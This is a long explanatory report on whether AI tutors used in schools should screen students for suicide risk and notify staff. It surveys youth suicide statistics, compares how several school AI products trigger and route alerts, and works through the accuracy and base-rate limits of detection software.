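# Should AI Tutors Screen Students for Suicide Risk and Notify Their Schools?

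## What AI tutors see and what suicide screening means

An AI tutor is a chatbot that a school or family gives a student for help with learning. It runs on a language model, a program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to predict the next words, so a student can type almost anything and get a fluent answer. Most of what students type is schoolwork, but a student halfway through an essay on a novel might stop and write that they don't want to live anymore.

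The tutor then has to respond. It may also be connected to software that scans messages for signs of suicide risk and emails school staff when it finds any, as some products in schools already do. So schools, parents and developers have to decide whether they want a tutor to look for suicide risk and, if so, whom it should tell. Anyone reading this who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States at any hour to reach a trained counselor. Readers elsewhere can call a national crisis line or their local emergency number.

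### Why students confide in a chatbot

Students confide in chatbots partly because they are convenient. In *Pupils are confiding in AI chatbots* (2025), an article in the British education magazine Tes, Michael Green of the University of Greenwich points out that a bot always responds, rarely judges and mirrors the user's tone.

Students also have reasons to avoid asking people for help. Of the 3.7 million US adolescents who had a major depressive episode in 2025, 57.7% got mental health treatment, according to the yearly household survey run by SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use. *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*, from the Jed Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity, lists the reasons teenagers gave for going without treatment. About 87% thought they should be able to handle it on their own, 63% worried about what people would think or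 say, and 57% worried that their information would not stay private. A chat window seems to get around all these concerns. But a school's tutor has little of the privacy it appears to offer, because students usually log in through a school account and staff may be able to read the transcript. School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health* criticizes chatbots generally for giving teenagers a false sense of confidentiality.

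In The Hill's *Schools, parents face teen mental health crisis*, Alex Kotran, who runs the nonprofit AI Education Project, says the average guidance counselor is responsible for around 400 students and private care costs hundreds of dollars a week.

It is harder to tell how many students do this. An often-cited figure is that 72% of US teenagers had used AI as a companion at least once. It comes from a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 teenagers, published in July 2025 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology. Using a companion once doesn't mean much. School Library Journal reports a more useful figure from the same survey, which is that 12% said they used AI for emotional or mental health support. That figure covers all kinds of chatbots, and "support" could mean complaining about a bad day, so it is not a count of suicidal disclosures to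 school tutors. It does suggest that telling an AI about one's feelings was already ordinary by mid-2025. Some students who do this on their phones will probably do it on school laptops too.

They may also be the students whom adults most want to reach. Green cites a report by the online safety organization Internet Matters, which found that children who were already lonely or struggling with their mental health were more likely to turn to AI for comfort. Adults may not know what these children tell a chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, knew about his social anxiety but learned only after his death that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Raine was using a general chatbot, not a school tutoring product, but alerts are meant to tell adults about cases like his.

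Green objects that a bot can't notice body language or reach out to an adult. The first objection also applies to AI tutors, which receive only text and can't detect a student's expression, tone of voice, or a friend laughing in the next seat. The second depends on the product, since software attached to a school's tutor can email a counselor within moments.

### How common thoughts are, and how rare deaths are

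Suicidal ideation means thoughts of killing oneself, from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. A suicide attempt is something a person does to themselves with at least some intent to die. Self-injury without that intent is different, though a message about it can look much the same to software. In SAMHSA's 2025 survey, 11.2% of 12- to 17-year-olds reported it, and another 5.6% did not want to answer.

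Most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. *Community-based mental health interventions for reducing youth suicidal thoughts and behaviours* (Barker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 17% of pre-adolescents with suicidal thoughts later attempted suicide.

The newest figures on US high school students come from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs every two years with a nationally representative sample. According to CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026), 14% of students in 2025 had seriously considered suicide in the past year, down from 20% in 2023 and 22% in 2021. Attempts fell from 9% to 6% between 2023 and 2025, and about 1% of students had an injury from an attempt that needed treatment by a doctor or nurse. CDC finds no significant ten-year trend in thoughts or attempts, because the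 rates rose until 2021 and then fell.

SAMHSA's household survey gives lower numbers. Scaled to 100,000 young people, the results of the two surveys for 2025 look like this:

| In the past year | High school students (CDC) | Ages 12 to 17 (SAMHSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously considered suicide | 14,000 | 10,300 |
| Made a plan | 12,000 | 5,100 |
| Attempted suicide | 6,000 | 2,900 |

CDC's and SAMHSA's figures for suicide attempts differ by a factor of two. Age explains some of the gap, since SAMHSA includes 12- and 13-year-olds, but setting and wording probably explain more. Students fill in CDC's questionnaire anonymously at school, while SAMHSA's respondents answer in person or on the web as members of a household. According to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), adolescents could also choose "I'm not sure" or "I don't want to answer", which lets hesitant teenagers avoid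 saying yes. It's hard to say which survey is more accurate. The recent trend is also somewhat unclear. The Jed Foundation notes a slight rise in SAMHSA's teenage figures from 2024 to 2025, which CDC could not have picked up because it did not survey students in 2024.

Both surveys ask about *serious* thoughts. The student with the essay might answer no and still mean what they typed, so the share of students who could write such a sentence in a given year is likely above 14%. Even more students, a third of those in high school, told CDC that they felt persistently sad or hopeless.

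Suicide deaths are much rarer. Children's Safety Network's *Suicide Death Rates Among Adolescents Aged 10-19, 2021-2024* (2026) puts the national rate at 6.3 per 100,000 a year, with state rates from 2.9 in Massachusetts to 20.7 in Montana. Suicide is still the third leading cause of death at those ages, after unintentional injury and homicide. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports significant declines from 2021 to 2024 among people aged 10 to 24, mostly among boys and young men.

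In a high school of 1,000 students, CDC's percentages imply that about 140 seriously consider suicide each year and 60 attempt it. At the national death rate, the school would lose one student to suicide roughly every 16 years, or somewhat sooner in practice, because older teenagers die by suicide more often than ten-year-olds. Even a district of 50,000 students would expect about three deaths a year, which is far too few to show whether a new tool had prevented any. Tests of such a tool will have to measure suicidal thoughts or attempts instead.

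Suicidal thoughts and attempts are imperfect stand-ins for the risk of dying by suicide, because the students who report the most distress are not always the ones in most danger. Among high school students, 18% of girls had seriously considered suicide, compared with 11% of boys, and 8% of girls had attempted it, compared with 5% of boys. Yet across all ages, males die by suicide about four times as often as females, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organization.

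### Asking, scanning and answering

People use the word "screening" for several things that a tutor could do, and the differences matter a lot to the student.

Active screening means asking every student in a group set questions about suicide, whether or not they show signs of distress. A tutor could easily do this, for example by asking every ninth grader the same few questions before an algebra lesson. Screening must record students' names so that someone can follow up with those who answer yes. CDC's survey contains similar questions, but it is anonymous, so nobody can use it to find those students.

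Passive detection software reads what students write for other purposes and marks signs of suicide risk, without asking them any questions. It can identify students who would lie on a questionnaire or who become desperate within days of being fine, but not those who type nothing personal. It will also process a lot of writing about suicide by students who are in no danger, for example in essays on *Romeo and Juliet*.

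The student with the essay needed neither. They made a disclosure, meaning they told the tutor about suicidal thoughts. The developer still has to decide how the tutor replies. It could offer a crisis line, ask whether the student is safe right now, or encourage them to talk to an adult they trust. The worst choice would be to return to the essay. If the tutor asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", the question may match one used in screening word for word, but this isn't screening because the tutor is asking one student who has already raised the subject.

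Whether AI tutors should screen students involves at least two questions. One is whether a tutor should bring up suicide with students who haven't mentioned it. The other is whether software should search their schoolwork for signs of suicide risk. A parent might readily consent to a short questionnaire but hate the idea of a program scanning every draft their child writes. Even a successful trial of a questionnaire with a counselor next door is weak evidence for scanning essays. If schools reject both kinds of screening, students will still disclose suicidal thoughts, and the tutor will have to respond.

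Whether to notify is a further decision. Notification means telling a named adult, such as a teacher, counselor, parent or police officer, that a particular student may be at risk. A tutor could recognize a disclosure, respond kindly with a crisis number and tell nobody, or it could also send the student's words to the principal. The two responses are technically similar, since any tutor that replies sensibly to a suicidal message has in some sense already detected it. They are very different for the student, and many arguments about scanning are really about who finds out.

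### Judging a test

Any method of finding students at risk of suicide will miss some of them and flag others who aren't at risk. Three measures describe these errors, and a small invented example can illustrate them.

Suppose 200 students take a short questionnaire and 20 of them are truly at risk. The questionnaire marks 16 of those 20, so its sensitivity, the share of at-risk students it marks, is 80%. It correctly leaves 162 of the other 180 students unmarked, so its specificity is 90%. But it wrongly marks the remaining 18, so only 16 of the 34 marked students are at risk. The positive predictive value, the share of marked students who are truly at risk, is therefore 47%, and slightly more than half the names a counselor receives are false alarms.

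Positive predictive value also depends on how common the risk is in the group. The same questionnaire has a lower positive predictive value in a group with fewer students at risk, even though the test is no worse. This is a serious problem for software that reads everything every student types.

The usual remedy is two-stage screening, a short test followed by an interview with a trained person for everyone who tests positive. In the example, the interviewer sees 34 students instead of 200. Suppose the interviewer correctly clears 15 of the 18 false alarms and recognizes 15 of the 16 students truly at risk. The interviewer then refers 18 students for help, and 15 of them need it, a positive predictive value of 83%. But the interviewer never meets the four at-risk students whom the questionnaire missed, so designers usually set the first stage to flag too many students rather than too few.

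### From a message to treatment

Several steps lie between a student's message in the essay window and any lasting help. First, software has to detect the message, which it may fail to do. The tool then sends an alert, which is an automatic message to an adult. If the alert names the student, it is already a notification. A person reads the student's message in context and judges whether it is a quotation, a joke or a sign that the student is in trouble. Someone then responds, ideally by talking with the student that day, and perhaps by phoning a parent. The last step is treatment, if the family can get it.

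Students can drop out at every step between writing a message and reaching treatment. The software may miss the message, the alert may reach an inbox at eleven at night, the counselor may have 400 other students, or the family may agree to treatment but have to join a waiting list. As a rough illustration, if each of the five steps after the message works 80% of the time, about 33% of the students who wrote something reach treatment. A perfect detector would raise that only to 41%, because the other four steps would still fail at the same rate. False alarms go through the same process and take up counselor time that other students may need.

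## How school AI tools raise alerts today

When a student stops halfway through an essay to type that they don't want to live anymore, what happens next depends a lot on which of a dozen products they are using. Several would email a teacher within moments. At least one widely used chatbot would keep a transcript and probably alert nobody. Most public information about this comes from the companies' own help pages, which change often and describe how a product should work rather than how well it does.

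Five products roughly show the range. Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a nonprofit known for its free online lessons. MagicSchool and SchoolAI offer schools collections of AI tools, including tutors and chatbots for students. Flint gives classes an AI assistant called Sparky, and Playlab lets schools build their own AI apps.

### What sets off an alert

In all five, software checks the chat automatically, so the student doesn't have to ask for help or press anything.

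Khanmigo relies partly on an OpenAI moderation tool that scores text against categories such as harassment, violence and self-harm. Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* describes two levels of alert. A standard alert covers anything that might be inappropriate, including swearing and off-topic chat. A high-severity alert requires a high-confidence score from OpenAI's tool, for example for a violent threat or a sign that a student may harm themselves. But the confidence score measures how sure the software is that a message belongs in a category, not how much danger the student is in, so a blunt joke could easily score high.

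Flint also takes its categories from OpenAI's moderation rules. Lane's *Moderation in Flint* lists three for self-harm. One covers people who express an intention to hurt themselves, another covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and the third covers instructions for it.

MagicSchool used to depend on off-the-shelf tools too, but its staff found they handled the language of distress badly. It now also sends each student message to a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions to look for self-harm and mental distress. MagicSchool says this cut false alarms to about a third, in *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, an interview published by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

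MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* divides alerts into "Urgent" and "Flagged". Flagged alerts are for things a teacher can look at later, such as slurs or a request to have the AI write the whole assignment. Urgent alerts cover threats of violence and current thoughts of self-harm. They also cover expressions of hopelessness, persistent sadness or withdrawal, and any mention of the student's own past self-harm, including talk of recovery. A student who writes about having recovered from self-harm two years ago could therefore get the same label as one in immediate danger. If the third of high school students who told the CDC they felt persistently sad or hopeless all mentioned it to MagicSchool, staff could get urgent alerts about a third of the school.

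SchoolAI sorts alerts into safety and well-being, threats of violence, and sensitive or inappropriate content, but doesn't grade them by severity. SchoolAI's *Student Safety* says the system flags too much on purpose because the company would rather have a teacher look at a harmless conversation than miss a serious one. The company tells teachers to read the whole chat before acting.

### Who gets the message

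Khanmigo's alerts go mainly to teachers. If the student is working on an assignment, the email goes to the teacher who set it, according to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*. Otherwise, it goes to the primary teacher of each of the student's classes that the district has synced with Khan Academy, but not to co-teachers. A student with six classes might therefore set off six emails, and each teacher could reasonably assume that another had dealt with it. Parents get the alert only if the child has Khanmigo through them. If a child's school account is also linked to a parent, the school gets the alert, and the parent can find the flagged chat only by looking through the child's history.

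Administrators receive emails about high-severity flags only if someone in the district has manually added those administrators to a list, which starts out empty. Their emails clearly label serious issues, but emails to teachers look the same whatever the severity. A teacher who has received twenty emails about swearing can't tell from the format that the next one is about suicide. It is hard to see a good reason for this difference, especially when the teacher may be the only person who gets an email.

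SchoolAI emails its alerts to the teacher who launched the chat session. Administrators can add other recipients for each category of alert, including the student's other teachers or any email address, such as a counselor's. Schools couldn't change the notification settings in the first release, according to *How SchoolAI protects students with real-time safety monitoring* (Roberts, 2025).

MagicSchool alerts the teacher inside the app, and administrators decide who gets an email, either for the whole district or building by building.

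Flint and Playlab make it hardest for a district to leave self-harm alerts unassigned or turned off. Flint requires every grade to have at least one moderator, meaning a staff member who receives alerts, and lets schools turn off emails for every category except self-harm. According to Playlab's *Safety and moderation updates*, as of June 2026, Playlab sends most flags in a digest every 72 hours but sends self-harm alerts immediately to administrators the organization has designated. Each organization must designate at least one recipient, and nobody can turn off the self-harm alerts.

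Other companies rely more on school staff to turn alerts on. Brisk Teaching, which lets teachers turn materials into AI activities, requires each administrator to turn on alerts individually, according to its *Student Safety Notifications*. Skill Struck's chatbot emails alerts to teachers and administrators only if the school has enabled them.

The alerts also differ in how much they reveal about the student. Flint's email gives the student's name, the category and a link to the full chat. Brisk's email links to the conversation but leaves out the name unless the administrator has asked for it. Kira Learning's *AI Companion* shows the teacher who the student is and what they said. In most of these products, the teacher can then read the rest of the conversation, including what the student typed before the sentence that set off the alert.

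A district could also give students Google's Gemini. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that administrators of the school version, Gemini K–12, had minimal ability to receive alerts about concerning content. They could look up transcripts in Google Vault, an archive for workplace and school accounts, but they would need a reason to look. Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* describes a New York Times report that Google turned on a Gemini tab in its Classroom software for many younger students in August 2026. The change affected only schools that had already given students access to certain Gemini products, but several administrators said they learned of it afterward.

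### What the student sees

Khan Academy tells every child with access to Khanmigo that parents, teachers and administrators can see their chats (*What safety features does Khanmigo have?*). Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* explains that an alert means the system found something that might break the community guidelines, and it lists references to self-harm alongside profanity and bullying. This is unfortunate for a student who has admitted to suicidal thoughts, because it makes them sound as if they're in trouble.

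In MagicSchool, the district chooses between two responses for each category. "Flag Only" marks the message for review. "Block Student Message" shows the student a message the district has written, and the chat can then continue. Either way, staff get an alert if the district has set one up. The student chatbots can also suggest resources in their replies. The in-chat notices listed in MagicSchool's *Student Safety Updates* remind students that they are talking to an AI, suggest breaks and warn them when a chat is about to reach its limit of roughly 50 messages. None of these notices mentions that staff may read the chat, so students have to learn that from their school.

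According to Roberts, SchoolAI's chatbot responds with empathy and encourages the student to talk to a trusted adult. The teacher can also pause the chat. Flint lets each school write instructions for how Sparky should reply and suggests including contact details for the counseling office, so the quality of the reply depends on whoever writes the instructions. Skill Struck's chatbot instead stops responding on the topic, according to the company's *What Happens When a Student Is Flagged for Self-Harm or Violent Language*.

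### The products compared

The table covers the five main products. "Not described" means the company's help pages don't mention it, though a company may do more than it documents.

| Product | Trigger | Recipient | Human review before the alert | After-hours cover | Notice to the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Anything that may be inappropriate, with a higher tier for severe content | Assigning or primary teachers, plus any listed administrators for severe content | Not described | Not described | Adults can see chats |
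| MagicSchool | Urgent and Flagged categories | Teacher in the app, plus chosen staff by email | Not described, though some districts hire outside reviewers for after-hours flags | Alerts go out at any hour | AI reply, or the district's own message |
| SchoolAI | Three categories of concern | Teacher who launched the session, plus any added recipients | Not described | Some customers can limit chat hours | Reply pointing to a trusted adult |
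| Flint | OpenAI's categories, plus one for relationship building | Grade moderators and class owner | Not described | Not described | Reply that follows the school's instructions |
| Playlab | Self-harm, plus other flagged content | Designated administrators for self-harm | Not described | Self-harm alerts go out at once | Not described |

The entries in the human review column vary the least. Khan Academy describes human review as a way to improve the system's accuracy over time, not as a check before each email. The first person to read the student's sentence is therefore usually a teacher or administrator, who may have no training in suicide risk. Alerts go out faster because they don't wait for a reviewer, but school staff have to deal with every mistake the software makes, and a mistaken alert may reveal something very private to the student's own teacher.

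Coverage outside school hours is limited. MagicSchool keeps monitoring at night if a teacher leaves a chat room open, but someone has to be awake to read a midnight alert. SchoolAI lets administrators limit Sidekick, its general student chat, to hours when staff are around, but it offers this setting only to customers it calls Scale Partners.

### What the district decides

A district that buys one of these tools also has to make decisions that can look like technical settings. With Khanmigo, it decides whether any administrator is notified of a severe flag. With MagicSchool, it decides who gets emails, which of the most severe categories trigger them, and whether to block or flag. With SchoolAI, it decides whether to alert anyone besides the session's teacher. Two districts using the same product can therefore give students very different protection, and parents and students probably won't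 know which kind they have.

MagicSchool advises districts to start with all relevant categories switched on, collect a few weeks of data and then cut back where staff are getting too many alerts. That is sensible for alerts about homework cheating, but for alerts about distress it depends on why there are so many. If most are false, cutting back makes sense, but if many students really do feel hopeless, the district would be turning off the alerts because it doesn't have enough counselors.

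Customers can't change which messages MagicSchool treats as urgent, and they can't prevent students from talking to Gemini about their mental health. Every company leaves the response to the school. MagicSchool and Playlab assume that schools have safety procedures and tell staff to follow them, while SchoolAI leaves the next step to the teacher's judgment.

### The monitoring industry

Schools were scanning students' writing before AI tutors existed. Fortune (2025) reported that thousands of US districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. Some of these systems can notify police as well as school officials.

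The best overview of this industry is O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss's *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2025). They searched a database of public contracts and an index of educational products, and narrowed 169 candidates to 14 companies that monitor students online and tie alerts to named individuals. Two people then independently coded what each company's website claimed between February and June 2024.

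All 14 companies used some form of automated monitoring. Ten (71%) said they used AI to flag student activity, and six (43%) said a human team reviewed the automated alerts. Twelve monitored students around the clock wherever they were, five monitored at least some activity on students' own computers or phones, and four gave individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score. Ten could send alerts to chosen administrators after hours, and two said they would contact law enforcement after hours when they thought it necessary.

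These figures describe marketing claims from more than two years ago, some of which have probably changed. They also count companies rather than students, and a company with human reviewers might serve far more schools than one without. Still, human review was at least a selling point in this industry, while the AI tutors' help pages barely mention it. O'Daffer and colleagues also found very little research on whether any of these products improve student outcomes. They suspect that students who have only a school device, often those from poorer families, are monitored more heavily than classmates with their own laptops.

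Monitoring companies have since extended their software to chatbots. In July 2025 GoGuardian (2025) announced that its Beacon software would scan students' conversations with services such as ChatGPT and Gemini for signs of self-harm. By that November several companies were selling schools similar software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025). A chat can therefore set off an alert even if the student isn't using the school's official tutor, and if they are, two systems may scan the same message.

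*Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Securly, analyzed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. About 1 in 50, or more than 24,000, raised a possible concern about violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. That averages about 18 per district over twelve weeks, or between one and two a week. The average district had only about 900 AI interactions in the whole period, so students in these districts had barely started using AI on school technology. If use grows tenfold and the rate stays the same, a district would have around 15 possible concerns a week to follow up.

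ChatGPT accounted for 42% of the interactions, Securly's own chatbot for 28% and Gemini for 21%. Educational tools such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI made up the other 9%. The sample includes only Securly's customers, so the shares may differ elsewhere, but the AI tutors' careful alert rules seem to apply to a fairly small part of what students type to AI at school.

### Parent alerts in consumer chatbots

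Companies that make general chatbots have built alerts too, but theirs go to parents. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death. A parent and a teenager first have to link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation if the software detects signs of possible self-harm. If the team sees signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, a text message and a phone notification unless they have opted out. The review takes time, and MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents could expect to hear hours after the conversation.

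Parents can't read the chats. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a notification contains only links to support and what a parent needs to help keep the teenager safe. Notifications are on by default once the accounts are linked. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is notified if the teenager does.

Meta followed in July 2026 with alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system picks out conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, and a person reviews each one before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway. The alert doesn't include the teenager's exact message (Constantin, *Meta will alert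 parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*, 2026), but it gives parents expert advice on how to start a conversation with their teenager. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when someone of any age seems at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year.

Anthropic limits its consumer chatbot, Claude, to adults, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Children still use its models through products like MagicSchool, under separate requirements for minors.

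A teenager who types the same sentence at home and at school is treated very differently. At home, someone at the company reads the chat first, the parent learns that something is wrong but not what the teenager wrote, and no alert goes out if the family never linked its accounts. At school, the teacher may have the whole conversation on screen within a minute, and the student can't unlink anything. The home version is slower but protects privacy better. Its weakness is that the teenagers who get along worst with their parents are probably the least likely to have linked accounts.

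### Detecting without asking

Everything described so far is passive detection followed by an alert. In the school tools, the alert usually identifies a particular student, so it also notifies the school. Companies have already built the scanning and reporting that people often discuss as a future possibility.

These products do not appear to include active screening. Their documentation doesn't mention asking every student set questions about suicide or giving a questionnaire at the start of term. The software responds only to what a student writes. Flint comes closest, because a school could instruct Sparky to question a student who seems distressed, but that would still be a reply to one student who had raised the subject.

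CollegeVine, which makes AI agents for colleges, has its agent hand the conversation to staff as soon as it detects a crisis signal, without asking clarifying questions. The company treats a missed case as a critical failure and an unnecessary handoff as the loss of a few minutes of staff time. This comparison leaves out the harm a false alarm can do to the student.

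## How accurately software detects risk in student writing

Any school that scans student writing will get false alarms and miss some students in danger. The number of errors depends both on the software, which has improved a lot, and on how few students are suicidal at any one time, which developers can't change. Companies rarely publish their error rates, so the evidence comes from tests on collected messages, a few districts' own records, and research on the questionnaires that schools could use instead.

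### From keyword lists to language models

The simplest detector flags any message that contains a word or phrase on a list. A keyword list is cheap, and staff can easily see why it flagged a message. But it doesn't account for who is speaking or what they mean, so it will flag an essay on *Hamlet*, a suicide prevention poster, and a student's complaint that "chemistry homework is killing me." It will also miss a student in despair who doesn't use a listed phrase.

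Classifiers handle some of this better. Developers collect thousands of messages, people label each one as risky or not, and a program learns which combinations of words go with which label. The program then scores each new message, and the tool sends an alert if the score is above a cutoff. A lower cutoff finds more students at risk but produces more false alarms. A classifier can learn that "killing me" near "homework" is usually harmless, but what it detects depends heavily on what its developers wanted to find. Companies built general moderation tools, such as the OpenAI one behind Khanmigo's alerts, to find content that breaks their rules, and a very sad student may write nothing that breaks them.

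The newest approach adds a second language model, separate from the tutor, that only assesses messages. Developers can use ordinary English to define each level of risk and instruct the model to check whether students are writing about themselves or a character, which should prevent most false alarms from *Hamlet* essays. MagicSchool's Haiku 4.5 check works this way. The second model can use only the context it receives, however. In the interview published by Anthropic, MagicSchool describes sending it the text of the student's message. If it receives nothing else, it can't take into account that the teacher assigned a monologue by a grieving prince.

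### How well language models judge risk

One recent test included the model MagicSchool uses. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels, from lowest to highest risk: mentions of suicide without any sign that the writer is at risk, passive thoughts or serious distress, active thoughts with signs of planning, and an attempt or immediate danger. The researchers ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation tool and a range of language models given instructions by the psychiatrist. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, matching the psychiatrist's level 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for the moderation tool and 25% for random guessing.

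That is lower than a school might expect, though 89% of Haiku's answers were within one level of the psychiatrist's. Every method did poorly on the level for passive thoughts and distress, which is probably where many students' messages would fall. None scored above 0.33 for that level on a 0-to-1 scale that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. A simple classifier based on word counts got 57% of all posts right without ever assigning that level, so a tool can have respectable overall accuracy while missing everyone at one level.

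A more powerful model isn't always better at this. Claude Fable 5, which cost about seven times as much to run, matched the psychiatrist only 52% of the time. Asking Haiku to reason before answering made it worse on the long Reddit posts but raised its accuracy from 72% to 77% on 405 short sentences written by clinicians. Messages to a tutor are usually short, so the second result may be more relevant to schools.

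The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and instructions and labeled the posts, so Haiku's lead partly reflects agreement with one doctor, though two other psychiatrists agreed closely with the labels on a sample of 20 posts. The bigger problem for schools is that every post came from a crisis forum, so the test can't show how often Haiku would flag ordinary homework as a sign of risk.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, half about a crisis and half harmless, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones were about things like appointments and insurance bills. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, sensitivity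 was 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%.

A 13-point drop in specificity makes the filter much less useful. If 2% of messages come from someone in crisis, about 72% of alerts would be right at the accuracy the company measured, but only about 12% at the accuracy the outside test found. School writing could easily be harder to classify than either dataset, because students write about murders in novels and exaggerate.

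Language models also often miss distress that is expressed indirectly. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI in caregiving relationships, measured how often four models recognized signs of crisis. On average, they caught 37% of explicit statements and 14% of indirect ones. The results were provisional and scored by another language model, and newer models may do better. Still, all four models were much worse at recognizing indirect statements, and many teenagers express distress that way.

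The choice of model also affects how many alerts a school receives. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of crisis. They agreed fairly well, splitting on only 204 items (6.8%), but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. If the models differed this much on student messages, a district could get about 50% more alerts by switching from GPT-5 to Claude, with no change in its students.

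*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic test, studied 20,000 real chats with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read a random 600 without knowing the software's results and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The software, a language model, had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value). It correctly left 99.2% of the other chats unflagged (its specificity). With only six cases, the true share of such chats it catches (its sensitivity) could be as low as 54%.

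Ash's other detector, which combines a classifier with a model that double-checks it, missed 80 conversations that clinicians confirmed as showing real risk. If all 456 conversations that both it and the judge flagged were also genuine, it caught at most 85% of the genuine cases. In one case, a user's later messages made sense only in light of earlier ones. The chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources, but the classifier did not flag them.

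At first the team sent clinicians any conversation that the judge flagged in at least one of four runs and that the classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the team raised the cutoff to three runs. The change seems to have done little harm here, because the clinicians found nobody at risk who had gone without crisis resources in the conversations flagged only once or twice. But even a company with psychologists on hand had to set its cutoff partly by how much they could read, and most schools have much less capacity.

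### Why most alerts are likely to be wrong

SEYLE, a large European school study, found that 4.2% of students were currently suicidal. At that rate, a district of 10,000 students would have 420 at risk. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 378 of them and miss 42. It would also wrongly flag 958 of the other 9,580 students. Staff would get 1,336 names, and 28% of them would be students at risk (the positive predictive value).

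False alarms outnumber real cases because so few students are suicidal. Better sensitivity barely helps, since even software that found all 420 suicidal students would have a positive predictive value of only 30%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At a specificity of about 96%, half the flagged students would be real cases.

Predicting suicide attempts is harder still. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) followed 130,028 young people aged 12 to 17 who had filled in a depression questionnaire at the outpatient clinics of a Philadelphia children's hospital. Within a year, 549 of them, or 0.4%, had a first suicide attempt in their medical records. At that rate, if a test flagged 80% of those who would attempt suicide and 10% of those who wouldn't, about 3% of the people it flagged would attempt suicide. But 0.4%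 is probably too low for this purpose, since many attempts never reach a doctor and others reach a different hospital. In CDC's survey, 6% of high school students reported an attempt in the past year, and at that rate about 34% of those flagged would attempt suicide.

| Software looks for | Truly at risk, of 10,000 | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
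| Students who are suicidal now (4.2%) | 420 | 378 | 958 | 28% |
| Attempts within a year, by medical records (0.4%) | 40 | 32 | 996 | 3% |
| Attempts within a year, by students' own reports (6%) | 600 | 480 | 940 | 34% |

All three rows assume 90% specificity, and the rows on attempts assume 80% sensitivity. A company could honestly quote 3% or 34% for the same software, depending on what it counts as an attempt, so a school should ask which definition the company used.

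Results from actual prediction software are closer to the low end. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies that mostly used health records to predict suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. Positive predictive values ranged from 6% to 17%, no better than older risk scales. Among people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide, the algorithms had classed more than half as low risk. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening.

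They also warn that positive predictive values look far better in studies where half the sample has the outcome than in real life. Verily's simulated messages were half crisis and half harmless, so the projection to 2% prevalence is more useful than the raw result.

Spittal and colleagues' finding is a strong reason not to treat an alert as a prediction, but it is weaker evidence against alerts themselves. A student who types that they want to die is describing how they feel now, which justifies checking on them even if nobody can predict an attempt. The "risk scores" that some monitoring companies give students are much harder to support.

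### Counting messages instead of students

Software checks students' conversations with AI tutors one message at a time, and MagicSchool alone moderates 8 to 10 million student messages a month. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless messages (a specificity of 99.9%), 9 million messages would produce about 9,000 false alarms a month. That is less than one for each of the 13,000 schools and districts on MagicSchool's platform, though the average is higher if only some of them use the student tools. At a specificity of 99%, there would be about 90,000 false alarms, or about seven per school or district.

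The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on what share of messages truly show risk, which outsiders don't know. If one in 1,000 messages shows risk, 47% of alerts from software with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would be correct. If one in 10,000 does, 8% would be.

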